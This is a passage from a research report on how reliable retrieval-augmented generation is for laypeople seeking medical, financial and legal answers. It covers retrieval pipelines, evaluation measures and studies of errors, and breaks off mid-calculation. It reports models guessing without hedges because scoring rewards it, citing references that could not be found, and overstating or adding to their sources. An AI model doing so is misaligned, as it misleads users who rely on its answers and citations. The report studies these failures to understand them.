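# How reliable retrieval-augmented generation is when novices use it for medical, financial and legal decisions

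## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what it promises

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. A search system first searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines, statutes or company filings, and picks out short passages that seem relevant. The model then writes its answer from these passages and usually links to them. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe the same two phases, retrieval and generation, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a September 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

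Developers adopted retrieval-augmented generation largely because language models state falsehoods fluently. These falsehoods matter most for readers who cannot spot them. Patients, small savers and people in court without a lawyer now ask such systems questions, and some act on the answers.

### Why a model answering from memory makes things up

Without a search, a model gives a closed-book answer, which it writes from what it has stored in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is usually called hallucination, which here means a false statement, or a false claim that a source supports a statement.

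Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues link writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do that task after a fashion, if one counts everything above some probability as valid. So a model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would also have to be good at recognising them. Turned around, and leaving out some small correction terms, this gives

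$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in telling valid from invalid}.$$

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. For facts like birthdays, the proof gives a minimum error rate. A model whose probabilities match its training text will err at least about as often as the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, we should expect at least a fifth of the model's answers about birthdays to be wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Much of what a patient or litigant needs to know, such as the time limit for one type of claim in one tribunal, is probably more like a birthday than like spelling.

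Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the way developers score models works against it. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of success beats abstention, that is, declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

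$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p>t$. With a threshold of 0.9, one error costs nine points.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated in principle. According to a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system combining a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because such a system avoids errors by leaving most questions unanswered, which users may not accept.

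A model's guesses would do less harm if they were worded as guesses, but *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the tested models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so a hedge is some reason to doubt an answer, though the lack of one offers little reassurance.

### From closed book to open book

RAG lets a model find a fact in text supplied to it, as in an open-book exam, so the model doesn't have to hold that fact in its parameters. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook AI Research.

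Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second network did the same for the question. The system multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products to get a relevance score, and it kept the highest-scoring passages, typically five or ten in training. A writing model then combined them. If $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $z$ a passage, the probability of the answer is roughly

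$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),$$

where the sum runs over the passages kept. An answer scores well if relevant passages make it likely. Most present systems do something plainer and paste the passages into the model's input alongside the question.

On Natural Questions, a test made from real search queries, the best version of RAG matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The strongest closed-book model in the comparison reached 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and the writing model in the RAG system had only 400 million. On another test set, WebQuestions, the gain was under one percentage point. When human judges compared short factual statements from RAG with those from the same writing model working alone, they found RAG more factual in 42.7% of pairs and less factual in 7.1%. These systems are very old for this field, so their scores are weak evidence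 about current products, but the comparison does isolate what the passages contribute.

Besides promising fewer errors, retrieval-augmented generation lets an operator replace documents in the collection without retraining the model, and a reader can check an answer against its source. Lewis and colleagues already suggested giving the system "a medical index", but warned that no outside source of knowledge is likely to be entirely factual.

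### One question from start to finish

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a sore back and asks a health assistant, "Which painkiller is safe with my blood thinner?" (The case and its guidelines are invented.) Errors can occur at six points before the patient takes a painkiller: the question, the document collection, the search, the writing of the answer, the citation and the patient's judgement.

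The question doesn't say which of several blood thinners the patient means or mention their past stomach ulcer, and a pharmacist would ask about both. Norbert Fuhr, in a talk that Hagen and colleagues summarise, observed that systems built on language models usually settle on the most probable meaning of a vague term. *Wrong with Confidence* examined a similar problem, questions with a missing reference, and found that only 5.7% of the 471 answers models attempted stated an assumption or noted the gap before answering.

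Before a patient asks a question, someone has chosen the guidelines the system searches, and software has split them into passages and computed a vector for each passage. If the right guideline is missing, out of date or written for another country's health service, later steps are unlikely to make up for it.

Next, the search compares the question with the passages and returns, say, four. Two are about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, which is the information the patient needs. Another is about aspirin after a heart attack. It scores well because aspirin is a painkiller that people also call a blood thinner, but the passage is irrelevant to the patient's sore back.

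The model now receives the question, the four passages and an instruction to answer from them. It writes that paracetamol is the usual choice and that the patient should avoid ibuprofen. It may drop a condition, such as a maximum dose, or add something from its training that none of the passages contains. It also attaches a citation to each claim, but the link after the paracetamol claim may lead to the passage on aspirin. A wrong link is easy to overlook. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in an experiment with 4,927 Americans that links raise trust in an answer whether or not they are valid.

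Finally, the patient reads the answer and acts. Even with a perfect answer, the patient can make a mistake, such as avoiding ibuprofen tablets but taking a cold remedy that contains ibuprofen.

Small failure rates compound across the six steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed in about 74% of cases. Real failures are not independent, and many do no harm, so this calculation only illustrates why a good score at one step is weak evidence about the whole process.

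### Faithful, correct and grounded

Faithfulness and correctness are easy to confuse. An answer is faithful if it agrees with the passages the model received, and correct if it agrees with the facts, whatever the passages contain. Suppose the current guideline tells warfarin patients to have an extra blood test if they take paracetamol every day for more than a week, that this advice is sound, and that the previous edition called for no test. Depending on which edition the model receives and what it says, its answer could be faithful and correct, faithful but incorrect, correct but unfaithful, or neither.

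| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The search returns the current edition, and the answer includes the extra test. | The search returns the old edition, and the answer repeats that no test is necessary. |
| **Not faithful** | The search returns the old edition, but the model gives the current advice from its training. | The search returns the current edition, but the answer tells the patient that no test is necessary. |

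An answer that is faithful to the retrieved text but wrong is an awkward case, because the model has followed its instructions exactly. Lewis and colleagues deliberately created this situation by asking their system who held 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system was right about 70% of the time. When it used the 2016 copy to answer questions about the leaders of 2018, accuracy fell to 4%. A system can also give a correct answer that the retrieved text doesn't contain. On Natural Questions, theirs got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

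An answer is grounded if the sources it cites support its factual claims and apply to the question. It is misgrounded if a cited source does not support the claim or does not apply, and ungrounded if its main claims cite nothing. The answer from the old edition is therefore faithful but misgrounded, since a superseded guideline no longer applies to this patient. The model that gave the right advice from training produced an ungrounded answer if it cited nothing, and a misgrounded one if it cited the old edition. Even a grounded answer can be wrong, because a current and applicable guideline can be mistaken.

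Testers can use software to compare large numbers of answers with their retrieved passages at little expense, which catches answers that are unfaithful to those passages. But when an answer is faithful to an outdated passage, somebody has to know that a newer edition exists to catch the error.

### Where people meet these systems

Most people encounter RAG in search engines, which now often show a written summary with references above the list of links. When Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in seven countries, 51% of the health queries returned an AI-written result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten US adults read such summaries. Professionals use narrower tools that search case law or medical literature, and vendors have advertised some of these tools as "hallucination-free".

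In a newer form of retrieval-augmented generation, called an agent, the model can search repeatedly. It writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. An agent can therefore recover from a bad first search, unlike the single-search system in the warfarin example. But it must eventually stop searching, and Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring also applies to systems with search. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a model that developers have rewarded for guessing may still guess.

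Surveys give an idea of how many people bring serious questions to AI:

- **Health.** Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.
- **Money.** About one in five Americans who sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, according to a Gallup poll on which Morga (2026) reported.
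- **Law.** In a British survey for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it.

These figures are for people who use chatbots or AI in general. A chatbot may search the web for one question and answer the next without searching, and the user may not notice the difference. The number of people who received a RAG answer is therefore smaller by an unknown amount.

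### Novices and high-stakes choices

In this report, a novice is a person without training in the field of the question, whatever their intelligence, general education or computer skills. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, distinguish expertise in a domain from expertise in searching. Their examples include an electrical engineer reading about a relative's chronic disease and a doctor looking for the legal rules on flying a camera drone. Both may search very well, but the doctor, who is an expert on the engineer's question, is a novice on the drone rules. Verberne and colleagues add that people searching outside their profession often need help judging whether information is credible, and a cited answer still leaves that judgment to them.

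A choice is high-stakes when the possible harm is large, hard to reverse and slow to become apparent. Late discovery matters as much as the size of the harm because it removes the chance to correct the mistake. A patient who takes the wrong painkiller may bleed internally for some time before noticing. A saver who moves a pension on bad advice may find out only at retirement, and a tenant who relies on the wrong deadline may learn of it only when the court rejects the claim. A professional would often catch such a mistake earlier, or at least answer for it. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* points out that a solicitor's client has professional oversight and an established complaints process, while someone who uses an AI tool directly may have neither.

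## Finding the right passages

A model can cite only the evidence the search finds. If the search misses the passage that warns warfarin patients about ibuprofen, the model has to rely on its training or decline to answer. How well the search works depends on how software splits the documents, how it compares them with the question, and what the collection contains.

### From documents to a ranked list

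The simplest way to split documents into passages is by length. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology* describes a system for heart specialists that works this way. The developers joined three cardiology guidelines and a scientific statement into one file, and software cut it into passages of 500 characters, roughly 80 words. Neighbouring passages shared 100 characters, so a sentence on a boundary was more likely to appear whole in one of them. With these settings, a guideline of 100,000 characters becomes about 250 passages.

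Cutting by length ignores meaning, so a warning can land in one passage and the list of patients it applies to in the next. *From PDF to Evidence* (2026) tested a method that instead splits clinical guidelines along their own structure, for instance by following the paths of a flowchart. The right page was in the top five results for 175 of 199 queries. It was outside the top ten for ten queries, six of which depended on a table. One query failed because it asked for the drug options for two types of lung cancer, which were in separate branches of a treatment chart, and no single passage covered both. Another failed because a recommendation on chemotherapy after surgery was diluted by the longer passage around it and ranked 22nd.

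Long texts also cause problems after the search has found them. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven of Google's Gemini models on patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Every model followed the guidance more closely when given a condensed excerpt than when given the full guideline, probably because the full text also contains advice for other kinds of patient.

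An embedding model computes the vectors for the passages and the question (1,536 numbers each in the cardiology system). Training has taught it to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, and the system compares the question $q$ with each passage $p$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of products that Lewis and colleagues used as their relevance score. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on the angle between them, so a passage doesn't score higher just because its numbers are large. If each vector had two numbers instead of 1,536, a question at (1, 2) would have a similarity of 1 with a passage at (2, 4), 0.8 with one at (2, 1) and 0 with one at (2, −1). The system then returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, five in this case. It returns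 five even if all of them are useless, unless the developers have set a minimum score.

Many systems also use keyword search, an older method. The usual formula, BM25, scores a passage higher for containing words from the question, gives rarer words more weight, and limits the advantage of repeated words and long passages. Keyword search suits exact terms such as drug names, while vector search handles paraphrase better. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) combine the two rankings with a common method called reciprocal rank fusion. A passage at rank $r$ in a list gets $1/(60+r)$ points, and the system adds up its points from both lists. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 0.0317 points, so it ranks above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307).

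The last step is reranking, which the cardiology system left out. A second model reads the question and a candidate passage together and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing precomputed vectors, so developers apply it only to a shortlist.

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, compared these methods for a maternal-health chatbot in India, using 100 artificial questions. Keyword search ranked at least one helpful passage in the top five for 43% of questions. Vector search did so for 67%, the two combined for 75%, and the combination with a general-purpose reranker for 83%. A reranker trained on medical searches reached only 74%. They still chose the medical reranker because, on real users' questions, it led to more correct and more complete answers and more often moved passages about danger signs up the list. Language models did the labelling and grading in both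 comparisons, so the exact figures call for some caution, but a better ranking score clearly doesn't always mean better answers.

### When question and document don't match

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question, so Jha and colleagues labelled passages that bear on the answer separately from those that are merely on topic. For example, a page about bleeding in pregnancy is on topic for a woman who asks whether to go to hospital, but it doesn't help her much if it omits the point at which bleeding becomes an emergency. Negation can also cause retrieval errors. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) gives the example of a clinical note in which a "diagnosis was ruled out", which shares most of its words with a note confirming the diagnosis. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a law applies in the user's country on the relevant date, or to which of two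 nearly identical company filings is the right one.

The opposite failure, in which the right passage is worded differently from the question, probably affects novices more. A patient may write "stroke" when the paper uses "cerebrovascular accident". Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, tested this with 25 questions about US public benefits, each written once in official language and once in everyday language, with the same correct rule for both versions. Searching a collection of 51 rules, BM25 ranked the correct rule in the top five for all 25 official versions but only 11 of the everyday ones. People ask about "food stamps" or say that their heat is about to get shut off, while the rules refer to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program and the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program. Adding a hand-made list that translated such phrases raised the everyday figure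 to 20. Sapru wrote both the list and the questions, so this is the most such a list could be expected to achieve.

Sapru tested only methods that depend on matching words. Vector search is partly meant to solve that problem, but it doesn't always succeed. In tests on farming advice, *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) found that vector search retrieved only 9.3% of the right documents in the top ten for farmers' colloquial questions, compared with 97.0% for safety questions that used chemical codes and the names of crop varieties. For example, farmers wrote about leaves turning yellow, while the documents named the virus. The two sets of questions weren't rewordings of each other, so vocabulary may not explain the whole gap.

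Laypeople's legal questions often lack the right terms, and *LegalMALR* (2026), a study of Chinese statute search, notes that they also often leave out facts and conditions that decide which statute applies. It proposes having several AI agents reinterpret the question from different legal angles, because one rewording usually commits the search to one reading. The kind of document matters too. Verberne and colleagues point out that statutes use very formal language, while court cases describe real people's situations more informally. A tenant's account of a dispute may therefore resemble an old case more than the statute that governs it.

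Even a capable model can miss the right guideline, especially when the patient's condition is unknown. In one of Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash read a patient's case and picked up to five titles from a library of 354 guidelines. Its picks included the right guideline 97.3% of the time when the task was to choose a treatment and the condition was usually known or suspected, but 56.1% of the time when the task was to work out what the condition might be. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot is usually trying to work out the condition, and describes the case less carefully than the researchers' scenarios did.

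### What curation can and cannot do

An operator can choose the documents in the collection, which is a large part of the appeal for novices because they are poorly placed to judge sources themselves. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built cancer chatbots that drew on the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, on Google results, or on no source. They asked each chatbot 62 questions, half of which the Center's website covered. They defined hallucinations as invented names and unsupported or incorrect statements that risked medical harm.

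On the questions the website covered, the GPT-4 chatbot using the Center's pages produced no hallucinations, and the GPT-4 chatbot using Google produced two in 31 questions. The difference was larger on the 31 questions the website didn't cover. The Center's chatbot answered none of them, though it also declined nine questions that the website did cover. The Google chatbot answered 16, and six of those answers contained hallucinations. It recommended a mushroom as a remedy for cancer. The chatbots without sources answered every question and hallucinated on roughly 40% of them. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better with poor web pages.

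Curation kept out poor sources, but it couldn't supply information the collection lacked. Operators also can't rely on a system to withhold an answer when information is missing. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* examined a chatbot that answered patients' questions before they consented to a procedure. With retrieval, the chatbot hallucinated five times, and four of those hallucinations concerned information missing from its source document.

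Researchers disagree about how much the choice of document collection matters. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) found that GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of questions about research findings correctly with a medical collection and 57.4% with a general one. The gap was smaller on medical exam questions, at 67.0% against 63.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared research abstracts and textbooks with Yahoo Answers and an online archive of doctors' replies, and found differences of less than two points in most settings. But they scored free-text answers mainly by word overlap with a reference answer, so an answer with a wrong dose could still score well. On one of their exam sets, where answers were either right or wrong, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% with textbooks and 74.0% with the doctors' replies. The scoring method may partly explain why good and poor sources gave such similar results elsewhere.

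Good sources also go out of date. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ Best Practice revised 283 of its US topics, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found clinically substantive changes in 140 of them. They tested the models on scenarios where the advice had changed. Without any documents, the models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Giving them the revised guideline raised this by 15 percentage points. When given the superseded guideline, every model did worse than it had with no guideline, so an outdated collection can be worse than none.

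Even retracted papers tend to remain in collections of research. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched a large scholarly corpus for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained about a third of them. In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 115 of 145 papers checked, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. This corpus was for training models, but a developer who copies the research literature wholesale into a retrieval collection could easily include the same papers.

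### Measuring what a search finds

To judge a search, experts first need a list of the facts that an adequate answer must contain. A passage is relevant if it supports at least one of them, fully or in part. Three measures follow:

- Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ passages that are relevant.
- Coverage@k is the share of the needed facts that at least one of the top $k$ passages supports.
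- Miss@k is the share of questions for which none of the top $k$ passages is relevant.

Suppose the search returns 16 passages for the warfarin question, and an adequate answer needs ten facts, such as the safer painkiller, its maximum dose and the signs of internal bleeding. Three of the passages are relevant, and together they support four of the facts. For a second question, about a rash, the search returns no relevant passages.

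| | Precision@16 | Coverage@16 | Complete miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warfarin question** | 3/16 = 18.75% | 4/10 = 40% | No |
| **Rash question** | 0/16 = 0% | 0% | Yes |
| **Both together** | 9.4% | 20% | Miss@16 = 50% |

Coverage can fall even when precision doesn't. If the three relevant passages all repeated the same fact, precision for the warfarin question would still be 18.75%, but coverage would be 10%. Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) saw something similar in *CA-RAG* when they added legal requirements to the search queries for drafting data-sharing agreements. Precision over the top six passages rose from 52.7% to 56.9% across three fields, but in finance the new passages supported fewer of the agreement's required clauses.

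Returning more passages can raise coverage and never lowers it, but it usually lowers precision and gives the model more irrelevant text to misuse. Lawyers searching case law accept this tradeoff because they generally want every relevant precedent and can discard the rest. A novice relies on the model to discard irrelevant passages and is unlikely to notice when a needed fact is missing.

### Two hundred medical questions, stage by stage

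*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses these measures in the most detail. The study used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 responses. The retrieved passages came from a collection of 23.9 million research articles, plus textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. A vector search using MedCPT, a model trained on medical search logs, selected the top 16 passages.

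Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations. Nine medical students compared every passage with each of the 1,924 facts needed for adequate answers, and traced the references in the responses back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the responses were factual and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the needed facts. Coverage was higher for patients' questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%), despite the earlier evidence on lay vocabulary. An exam question typically describes a case, and the evidence needed to answer it may concern a disease that the question never names and a similarity search can't infer.

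More relevant information was lost when the models chose which passages to cite. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and 43.0% of those Llama cited. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it had received, and Llama 27.4%. As a result, the passages GPT-4o cited covered only 30.6% of the needed facts, and those Llama cited covered 22.1%. Some references, including about a third of Llama's, matched no retrieved passage. The team searched for a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

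The answers were slightly worse with retrieval than without it. The share of GPT-4o's responses in which every statement was factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a drop of 12 responses out of 200, and Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Responses also became less complete, most clearly Llama's, which contained 5.3 percentage points less of the needed content. One GPT-4o response gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer included material from them.

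To examine why extra evidence would make an answer less complete, Kim and colleagues sorted the needed facts by what had happened to their supporting passages. They compared how fully the same model conveyed each fact with and without retrieval.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved and cited** | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
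| **Retrieved but not cited** | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| **Not retrieved** | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The last row is the most informative. Llama conveyed 46.7% of these facts from memory without retrieval, but only 39.4% when given 16 passages that didn't mention them. The models seem to have limited their answers to what the passages covered and left out facts they would otherwise have included. The first two rows are harder to interpret, because a model that leaves out a fact is unlikely to cite a passage for it, so the omission could cause the missing citation as easily as the reverse.

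Statements were also more often factual when they cited a relevant passage, meaning one that contained something a good answer needs. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 97.1% and 95.2%. The experts did not check whether each citation supported the sentence it was attached to, so these figures don't measure how often answers were misgrounded.

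These results come from one configuration, with a single search, one main retriever and two models from 2024. Kim and colleagues chose it after surveying 35 published medical systems, so it is typical of the research, but they did not test commercial products for doctors or agents that search repeatedly. The experts agreed only moderately on factuality (0.512, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and much more on whether passages were relevant (0.757). The evidence that the search performed poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o's factuality fell by six points.

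### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weak points. To find better passages, they had the model draft an answer without retrieval and used the draft, minus its references, as the search query. A draft is likely to contain technical terms and candidate diagnoses that the original question lacks. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained a filter on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements. The filter screened the top 256 results and kept at most 32. If none were left, the model answered without passages.

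The test of this "enhanced RAG" covered nine models and 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and lists the models in order of their score without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
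| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

The repairs beat conventional RAG for all nine models, by between 0.4 and 4.5 points. Compared with no retrieval, though, the benefit was generally smaller for stronger models, and the two strongest gained nothing. On 1,278 published clinical cases, conventional RAG lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points, and the repairs restored four of them. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained most. On 2,019 real dermatology records, its first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 10.5 points more often with the repaired pipeline than without retrieval.

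The search itself improved less than these scores might suggest. Experts examined the passages for 27 of the clinical cases and found that coverage in the top eight had risen from 33.6% to 41.1%. Of the passages the model cited, 36.3% were still irrelevant, and the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from five to six. When the search uses a draft answer, a wrong draft misdirects the search. In one child's case, the draft favoured a parvovirus infection, and the search never found evidence for the correct diagnosis, a bacterial infection called ehrlichiosis.

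Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained nothing because they already knew most of what the passages contained, and irrelevant passages could still mislead them. Benchmarks mostly test such established knowledge. They rarely cover last month's guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records, though access to such material is the main reason for using retrieval in medicine.

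The results from Bergamaschi and colleagues fit that explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the BMJ guidance in 83.1% of 3,200 general scenarios without documents, and in 96.2% when the researchers gave it the right excerpt. So even a strong model can gain a good deal from the right passage, if the system retrieves it. But part of the gain comes from the test's design, because the researchers took the grading criteria from the same guidelines as the excerpts.

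## Writing and citing the answer

The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on both the retrieved passages and the model's parameters. The finished text doesn't show which words came from a passage and which from training. The model writes citations the same way, so a citation isn't a record of where the words came from, even though it looks like one.

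### When the passages lack the answer

Suppose the warfarin patient also asks how much paracetamol to take, and none of the passages gives a dose. The model can report that the dose is missing, or it can add one from its training. The added dose may be right, but the patient will probably assume it came from the guideline.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often models fill such gaps. It calls passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition doesn't require the passages to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 human-labelled cases with 93%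 accuracy, and the team then used it to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets.

Passages improved accuracy overall but made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Even with insufficient passages, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, which Joren and colleagues attribute mostly to knowledge from training. A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers, which makes it harder to choose a threshold for abstention.

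Commercial products differ widely in how often they answer when the documents lack the needed fact. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three products the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to state the needed fact, so the products should have declined to answer those questions. Over three runs, CustomGPT.ai answered them 9 of 54 times (16.7%), OpenAI's product 12 times (22.2%) and Google's 53 times (98.1%). Across the whole test, each product was right at least 97% of the time when it answered, but only 45 of the 74 answers to the 18 unsupported questions were right.

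CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, and 18 questions are too few to rank the two more cautious products. Caution also had a drawback, because CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of all questions even though the collection covered nearly all of them.

A single instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote questions in three parts and supplied reference material for only some of the parts. One question was whether a migrant to Britain must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family gets it too. With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that lacked material, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 90%. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short cut these rates to 0% and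 6%.

Bailenson and You saw a similar effect in a university course, where 89 students logged "egregiously wrong answers" from an assistant built on the course materials. The assistant gave more than twice as many when it could also draw on ChatGPT's general knowledge.

However, instructions don't always work. In the commercial test, Google's product was instructed to decline but answered almost every time. One reason may be that the documents were about the right subject but lacked the needed fact. Models easily recognise irrelevant passages. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five irrelevant documents per question and detected this in 94% to more than 99% of cases.

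Models are worse at abstaining when a passage is closely related to the question but doesn't answer it. *LABEL* (2026) tested three small models on which diseases a drug treats and which rule out its use. When the passage didn't mention the disease, the models chose "not enough information" 26 to 33 percentage points more often. When it named only the wider family of diseases, they abstained less and often picked a related disease. For example, a passage about inflammatory bowel disease might lead a model to name Crohn's disease when the warning concerns ulcerative colitis. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on passages with controlled flaws. On tasks with several documents, even leading models got the decision to refuse right less than half the time, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

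A model that stays within its passages can still overstate them. Most of the errors that remained after Mohammadi added the instruction were overstatements. The statement that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no". A stricter grading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found unsupported additions in 17% of the covered parts for Claude Haiku and 19% for Llama, compared with 2% and 8% from the original grader. Mohammadi's own labels matched the stricter grader on only 22 of 30 parts, so the true rate is uncertain. These errors matter to a novice because the omitted exception may be the one that applies to them.

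### When a passage contradicts the model's training

Retrieved passages are supposed to correct what a model learned in training when that information is wrong or outdated. But a model that relies on the passages will also repeat their errors, even when it would have answered correctly without them.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both effects with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. The researchers asked six models each question without a document, and then with a document in which they had either kept the original answer or changed it. In one example, the original document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and corrected this to 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the dose in the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg.

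The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer when either the document or the model's first answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Document right, memory wrong | Document wrong, memory right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

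Whether deference is a fault depends on the quality of the documents. Let $q$ be the share of these conflicts in which the document is right. A model that always followed the document would be right with probability $q$. Claude Opus adopted 90.1% of the right answers in documents and kept 58.5% of its own right answers, so it would be right with probability

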